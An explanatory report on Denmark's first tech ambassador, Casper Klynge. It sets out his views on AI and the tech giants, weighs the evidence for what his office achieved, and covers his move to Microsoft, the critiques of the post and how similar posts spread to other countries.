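In 2018 Klynge thought about AI mostly in terms of jobs. He told the Internet Health Report that AI combined with automation would have a massive impact on white-collar as well as blue-collar work, and joked that it might one day make diplomats obsolete. A year later he was more worried about deception. He told Rubin and Bojesen that his office was talking to several companies about deepfakes, fake video or audio made with AI, because they could do great damage to public debate before an election. He thought the world had so far seen only a small part of the problem.

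He also wanted governments to pay more attention to facial recognition. In the VentureBeat interview, he cited Hong Kong, then in the middle of mass protests, where he thought people could see how the technology might be used for "control and surveillance".

Klynge was fairly positive about Europe's AI industry, though he said he was no expert. He thought Europe had plenty of good start-ups and data scientists but did not turn the start-ups into large companies. As soon as one became attractive, a bigger technology company from America, Asia or Europe typically bought it.

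China worried Klynge more. He described data as the "rocket fuel" of AI systems and said that China had basically unlimited access to it, while Europe gave individuals many rights over their data. He thought this might let China build much more advanced systems that would "sweep the market" worldwide, though he called this a "big question mark". In response, he wanted Europe and the United States to work very closely together.

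China did not dominate the AI market by December 2026. The strongest public AI models came from the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, although Chinese developers were only some months behind and made the best models that anyone could download. Computing power may have mattered more than data. The research group Epoch AI estimated that one of China's largest AI data centres had only about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest (*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, November 2026).

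### What can he take credit for?

Klynge told VentureBeat that he judged his performance by whether he could "get more stakeholders around the table". By that standard he did fairly well. Besides the San Francisco meeting, his office helped convene a summit on "Global Governance in the Digital Age" at a Copenhagen technology festival in September 2018. The government's 2019 paper mentions a closed-door meeting Denmark held on the situation in Myanmar with other governments, civil society, the media and the industry. There is good evidence that these meetings took place but none that they changed anything, and the paper does not give an outcome for the Myanmar meeting.

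He also told The National that success would mean making the companies "more accountable, more responsible". That is much harder to achieve, and there is less evidence that he did.

Klynge told the Chatham House audience that Denmark had put forward a "non-paper", an informal discussion document, urging NATO to focus more on emerging and disruptive technologies. NATO's leaders had met in London the week before, and he was "a little bit disappointed" that their declaration gave the subject only a sentence and a half. The declaration NATO published includes the words "We are addressing the breadth and scale of new technologies" but does not mention Denmark. NATO did more that month than his remark suggests, also adopting a roadmap for adapting to new technology, including AI and quantum technology, according to DIGITALEUROPE (2020), a European industry association. DIGITALEUROPE does not credit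 Denmark with the roadmap, and other allies may well have wanted the same thing. There is only Klynge's word that the Danish paper existed, and little reason to doubt it, but the paper's influence is unproven.

Klynge's alliance on responsible technology was still only a plan when he described it in December 2019, less than three months before he left. In 2021 the Danish foreign ministry launched Tech for Democracy, which produced an Action Coalition on Responsible Technology made up of business, civil society, academics and governments. The name and the mix of members are very close to what Klynge had proposed, so his idea may have continued after he left. However, the Danish Institute for Human Rights' *Action coalition on responsible technology* does not trace the coalition to his plan. The companies it lists as partners include Ericsson and Telia, two Nordic telecoms firms, rather than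 the tech giants Klynge had been trying to reach.

**Reporting to Copenhagen.** The evidence here is stronger, though it comes from his own office. According to *Danish Government Partners*, a page by the Office of Denmark's Tech Ambassador, three Danish ministries, covering business, research and climate, placed their own staff in the office to get information back to Denmark. This suggests that they found the office useful. The national cyber security strategy also gave the ambassador a role in the government's dialogue with technology companies. There is no public record of what the office reported or whether it led to changes in Danish law.

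The same page comes closest to showing that a company acted on Klynge's request. It mentions that, in urgent cases, the authorities had asked the tech ambassador to take specific concerns to social media companies, but not what the concerns were or how the companies responded. A company might have removed something at Denmark's request, and neither side would necessarily have wanted to publicise that. But Klynge's office was under pressure to show results. His political adviser, David Tarp, told the Mountain View Voice that it was up to them to prove that the concept worked, and a success with a named company would have been the obvious way to do so.

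Later official records do not show what Klynge achieved. The Danish Ministry of Foreign Affairs has published numbered results for its technology diplomacy, including work with the five social media platforms that Danish children use most, but these cover 2021 to 2023. In Danish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *URU alm. del* (2023), a member of parliament asked how the tech ambassador's work with the tech giants was going. The foreign minister described a "critical and constructive" dialogue, but by then Klynge's successor was the ambassador.

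## Why did his move to Microsoft matter, and how has his tenure been judged?

The move mattered because Klynge had been Denmark's representative to technology companies and went straight to representing one of them in its dealings with governments. There is no evidence that he did Microsoft any favours as ambassador, but the new job made his praise of the company harder to take at face value. Two Danish researchers have since judged that the original plan was too ambitious and gained too little access. The foreign ministry kept the post anyway, and more than two dozen countries now have tech diplomats of some kind.

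### From Palo Alto to Brussels

On 17 January 2020, Microsoft (2020) announced that Klynge would become its vice president of European government affairs from 1 March. He would run the company's public policy work across Europe from Brussels and report directly to its president, Brad Smith. Klynge left the ambassadorship at the end of February, according to The Copenhagen Post. So for about six weeks after the announcement, he was still Denmark's ambassador to the tech industry, including Microsoft. It isn't publicly known what he did in those weeks, or when he and Microsoft first discussed the job.

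His predecessor at Microsoft, John Frank, moved to New York to open an office representing the company to the United Nations, somewhat like a country's UN mission. Microsoft announced that move and the hiring of Klynge, an ambassador, in the same press release. Klynge had told GovInsider in 2017 that such companies were "foreign policy actors in their own right". Both decisions fit that description, although companies kept lobbyists in Brussels long before anyone compared them to states.

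People kept asking Klynge whether the move had been an enormous change. Four months into the job, he wrote in *New crew, (almost) same mission* that "in many ways, this move represents continuity". He used to help governments understand the industry, and now he was helping Microsoft "understand and support European priorities". He was glad to be back in the city where his international career had begun, though the pandemic closed the office two weeks after he started and he had to meet European commissioners by video.

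Klynge's role changed greatly when he went from ambassador to vice president at Microsoft, because he now had to take the company's side rather than the government's when the two disagreed.

### The revolving door

The revolving door is the movement of officials into jobs with the companies they dealt with in office, and back. One worry is that officials who might want a job at a company have a reason to go easy on it while still in office. Klynge had praised Smith in public, and in December 2019, little more than a month before the announcement, he made a point of exempting Microsoft from his criticism of the industry. The public evidence fits this worry, but it also fits the possibility that Microsoft was simply the most open of the companies and that this led to both the praise and the job offer.

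Another worry is that an official who joins a company takes along knowledge and contacts from government. Klynge had spent two and a half years hearing what Danish ministries and other countries' diplomats thought of the technology companies. Microsoft hired him to strengthen its relationships with the EU institutions and European governments. Knowing what those governments worry about and whom to call is very useful in that job, even if he never passed on anything confidential.

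As ambassador, Klynge had little to give Microsoft, because he could not fine a company, license its products or award it a contract. His case is therefore milder than that of an official who awards a contract and then joins the contractor. Experience in both government and business can also be useful. Klynge had often complained that governments and companies didn't understand each other, and at Microsoft he could explain European concerns to its managers. But he would be doing so as an employee, and only as far as the company's interests allowed.

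No criticism of the move from Danish politicians or the ministry has come to light. The Copenhagen Post's article on his successor mentions the Microsoft job in a single sentence, without comment. Nor is there any sign of a cooling-off rule that would have made him wait before joining a company he had dealt with. Someone may still have objected, and such a rule may have existed, but he started at Microsoft as soon as he left the ministry, without a waiting period.

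### What he argued for Microsoft

Much of his writing at Microsoft concerned the EU's planned rules for "gatekeepers", the large platforms that other businesses depend on to reach their customers. Microsoft published two posts signed by him and Rima Alaily, a senior competition lawyer at the company: "How Europe can take the lead in setting new rules for gatekeeping platforms" in September 2020 and "Microsoft supports new rules for gatekeepers" in May 2021. Between the two, he published "It's time to make tech fit for Europe" under his name alone. By December 2021, according to the list of his posts at Microsoft, he and Alaily were calling on lawmakers to "make the Digital Markets Act effective". That law contained the gatekeeper rules.

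| Subject | Klynge as ambassador | Klynge at Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that call for regulation or more responsibility | Unsure how much of it was "window dressing" (2019) | "We should welcome" them, even if they are late (2020) |
| Governments' ability to set rules | Technology moves too fast for them to do it alone (2018) | Europe will keep setting the global pace (2020) |
| Insight into how companies' systems work | Necessary for good regulation (2019) | Absent from *New crew, (almost) same mission* (2020) |
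| Europe and the United States | Should work very closely together on AI (2019) | "The Case for a Transatlantic Technology Alliance" (2021) |

Klynge still supported regulation after he moved to Microsoft. If anything, he sounded keener on it than in May 2018, when he told The Washington Diplomat that Denmark favoured a "light touch". In *New crew, (almost) same mission* he praised the EU for leading on rules for AI and cited its data protection law as proof of its influence.

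But a company can support a law because it expects the law to hurt its competitors more. Gatekeeper rules were an obvious problem for Google and Apple. Microsoft had less reason to fear them, although they might still apply to it because it owned Windows and LinkedIn. Klynge's own doubts about Google and Facebook in 2019 apply equally to the posts he signed a year later. Since supporting rules in general costs a company very little, a better test is whether Microsoft argued for provisions that would have cost it money.

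Klynge's argument was closest to Microsoft's interest on "digital sovereignty", the idea that Europe should have more control over the technology it uses. He adopted a definition from Margrethe Vestager, then a vice-president of the European Commission. By his account, she held that sovereignty need not mean doing everything in Europe, as long as Europe has the final say over the rules. This position is reasonable and fits his earlier wish for close cooperation with the United States. It is also the version of sovereignty that lets an American company keep selling to European governments.

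By October 2022 Microsoft had given Klynge's job to Nanna-Louise Wildfang Linde, a lawyer who had been with the company since 2005 (Linde, 2022, *Protecting fundamental values and driving technological progress in the EU*). According to The Org, in November 2022 Klynge became a senior vice president of Dansk Erhverv, the Danish Chamber of Commerce, and joined the Danish government's digitalisation council.

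### "Far too broad and unrealistic"

The most critical Danish assessment came in 2021 from Adam Fejerskov and Robin May Schott of the Danish Institute for International Studies (DIIS). They accepted that the thinking behind TechPlomacy had "seemed pioneering", but saw the companies' lack of interest in diplomatic relations, and the resulting poor access, as only part of what had gone wrong.

Fejerskov and Schott also thought Denmark's ambitions were "far too broad and unrealistic", because they extended to areas where the Danish foreign service has no influence. Their main example is cyber security. Denmark has commercial and security reasons to care about how countries regulate cyberspace and deter attacks, but Fejerskov and Schott doubted that it could do much about either.

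They also objected to combining political pressure on the companies with promotion of Danish business. That criticism may apply more to the original mandate than to Klynge's actual work, if his estimate that commerce took 5 or 10 percent of his time was right.

Fejerskov and Schott wanted the second phase to have a single priority, the inequalities that technology makes worse. They cited facial recognition that fails more often on people of colour, recruitment software that scores women lower and automated welfare systems that penalise poor parents. They did not expect the companies to fix these problems themselves, and pointed to Google's dismissal of Timnit Gebru, a head of its AI ethics team, in December 2020.

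Their practical advice was to spend less effort on changing the minds of Silicon Valley's leaders and more on work Denmark already did:

- The ambassador should use the ministry's existing programmes and expertise on inequality.
- Denmark should raise the issue with its UN partners, some of which hold huge amounts of data on vulnerable people.
- It should pay for research and investigative journalism that documents the harm, which negotiators could then use.
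- It should press for regulation through the EU, including on digital taxes, and through the UN.

Fejerskov and Schott's criticism is stronger than their recommendations. Klynge himself had complained about access, so he and the researchers agree on that point. But if Denmark is too small to influence cyber security, it is not obvious why it would have more influence over bias in Google's search results. The researchers call inequality "a monumental challenge" and suggest breaking it into parts, but Denmark could have done the same with cyber security. Their best suggestion is to start with aid programmes and partnerships, because Denmark helps pay for those and has a say in which technologies they use.

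Klynge could reply that he had called the post "virgin territory" before he started. That is a fair defence of trying, but an experiment also needs a way to tell whether it has failed, and his own two standards led to different conclusions.

He also thought that companies changed mainly under pressure. I doubt Fejerskov and Schott would disagree.

If he was right, spending nine months to get one meeting with an executive was a poor use of an ambassador's time, and gathering 20 countries in San Francisco was a much better one.

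His successor, Anne Marie Engtoft Meldgaard, defended the meetings. In the Danish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Updating diplomacy*, she wrote that the effort of getting access is "well worth it" when a government has a specific problem to solve, but she gave no example of a problem solved this way. She added that a government must have something to offer, and that the companies are genuinely interested in understanding its concerns.

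### A relaunch and a second departure

Denmark named Engtoft Meldgaard tech ambassador in August 2020, after about six months without a permanent one. She was 33 and the youngest ambassador in Danish history, according to The Copenhagen Post. She came from the World Economic Forum, where she had worked with companies, governments and civil society on new technologies. The Danish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Meet the Ambassador* also lists a student innovation house she co-founded and a job as a political adviser in parliament, but no diplomatic postings. Klynge, by contrast, had come to the job from diplomacy.

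The new foreign minister, Jeppe Kofod, wanted "a new strategy and a relaunch of the tech initiative" and a more "goal-orientated" effort. This sounds like criticism of the first three years, although Kofod had inherited the post from Samuelsen and had his own reasons to want a fresh start.

The strategy came out in February 2021. Digital Watch's *Denmark's Tech Diplomacy Strategy* (2021) lists its three priorities as responsible and democratic technology, Denmark's security, and global rules based on democratic values and human rights. The strategy called on companies to take responsibility in proportion to their size and impact, and promised a council to advise the ambassador. It also included 21 public performance indicators so outsiders could check the ministry's progress. Fejerskov and Schott found it more critical of the industry than the earlier policy and noticed that the word "TechPlomacy"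 was less prominent.

Before its next strategy, in 2024, the Danish Ministry of Foreign Affairs moved the ambassador from Silicon Valley to Copenhagen and left a team in California. The ministry's *Denmark Seeks to Strengthen European Tech Diplomacy and Global Engagement* explained that supply chains, regulation and the war in Europe had made technology a much wider subject than the West Coast companies. Robin Niblett had suggested to Klynge in 2019 that the real work would move to political capitals, and he was at least half right. Engtoft Meldgaard added that relations with the American companies were now mature enough for her team to handle the daily work. If so, access had improved since Klynge's time, but hers is the only account of it.

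The ministry also became firmer about who should make the rules. Klynge had wanted companies to help write them, but the Danish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Strategy for Denmark's Tech Diplomacy* says that setting the rules "remains a political responsibility" despite the companies' enormous influence.

Engtoft Meldgaard also went to a technology company. A staff chart from the Danish Ministry of Foreign Affairs still listed her as head of its Techplomacy unit on 5 August 2026. Computerworld's *Dansk kvante-virksomhed* (2026) reported that by 3 September she was chief commercial officer of Sparrow Quantum, a Danish quantum technology company, and was calling for more Danish and European investment in the field. The revolving-door question applies to her as well, because quantum technology was part of her old office's work and the company wants public money. Sparrow Quantum is not Big Tech,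 though, and a Danish company's interests may be closer to Denmark's than Microsoft's are.

In the latest record, from 21 August 2026, the Danish Ministry of Foreign Affairs listed Louise Lund Henneberg as acting head of the unit. She is a career diplomat who previously led the ministry's work on international quantum cooperation, according to V2 Security's *Louise Lund Henneberg*.

### Did other countries follow Denmark?

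Many countries created similar posts after 2017, but Denmark's influence on those decisions is harder to show. Bjola and Kornprobst count more than two dozen countries with tech diplomats. Australia, Finland, Germany, Estonia, Spain and Sweden focus on cyber affairs, while Austria, Israel, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates use theirs more to build business and investment links with Silicon Valley.

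*Why more lower-income nations are engaging in tech diplomacy* (Cheney, 2022) also lists a British envoy to the United States, a Brazilian envoy in Silicon Valley and an EU office in San Francisco. India set up a division for new technologies in its foreign ministry in January 2020, and Senegal was considering appointing a digital ambassador.

Bjola and Kornprobst trace tech diplomacy as a practice to the Danish initiative. *Technological diplomacy and the international positioning of small states* (2026), an article in the journal Baltic Region, goes further, saying that the Danish post "triggered a wave of similar appointments". It also gives a lower number of countries, about 20, and gets the name of Denmark's ambassador wrong, so it is not the most reliable source. The evidence for Danish influence rests mostly on timing. Patricia Gruver of the Meridian International Center, an American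 nonprofit, gave Cheney a simpler explanation, that governments saw the companies' influence growing and realised they needed someone on the spot. They might have made these appointments without Denmark's example.

Some of the posts are also quite different from Klynge's. The Baltic Region article notes that Sweden's ambassador works within the foreign ministry's security department and has no offices abroad. Denmark gave Klynge a separate team on three continents.

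The same article judges the Danish post by what it did for Denmark's standing in the world. Since the 1990s, Danish technology policy has aimed to make the country a *foregangsland*, or pioneer, and appointing the first tech ambassador fits that tradition. By this measure Klynge's tenure went well, because people still mention it almost every time they write about tech diplomacy. The article also cites Denmark's high rankings for digital government, but those measure public services at home, not the ambassador's work.

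Bjola and Kornprobst focus more on how diplomats and companies deal with each other. They call tech diplomacy "polylateral", meaning that companies, civil society and others take part alongside states, and they ask whether these groups talk with or past one another. Klynge's story about the executives who removed 99% of illegal content is a good example of talking past one another. Bjola and Kornprobst still consider it an open research question whether tech diplomacy has a lasting effect.

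The meetings between governments have continued. Klynge and his Australian counterpart brought more than 20 countries to San Francisco in 2019. Denmark and Australia now lead a global network of cyber and tech ambassadors, and more than 30 countries attend its annual retreat, according to the Danish Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The ministry does not trace the retreat back to the San Francisco meeting, but the same two countries run it and the format is much the same.
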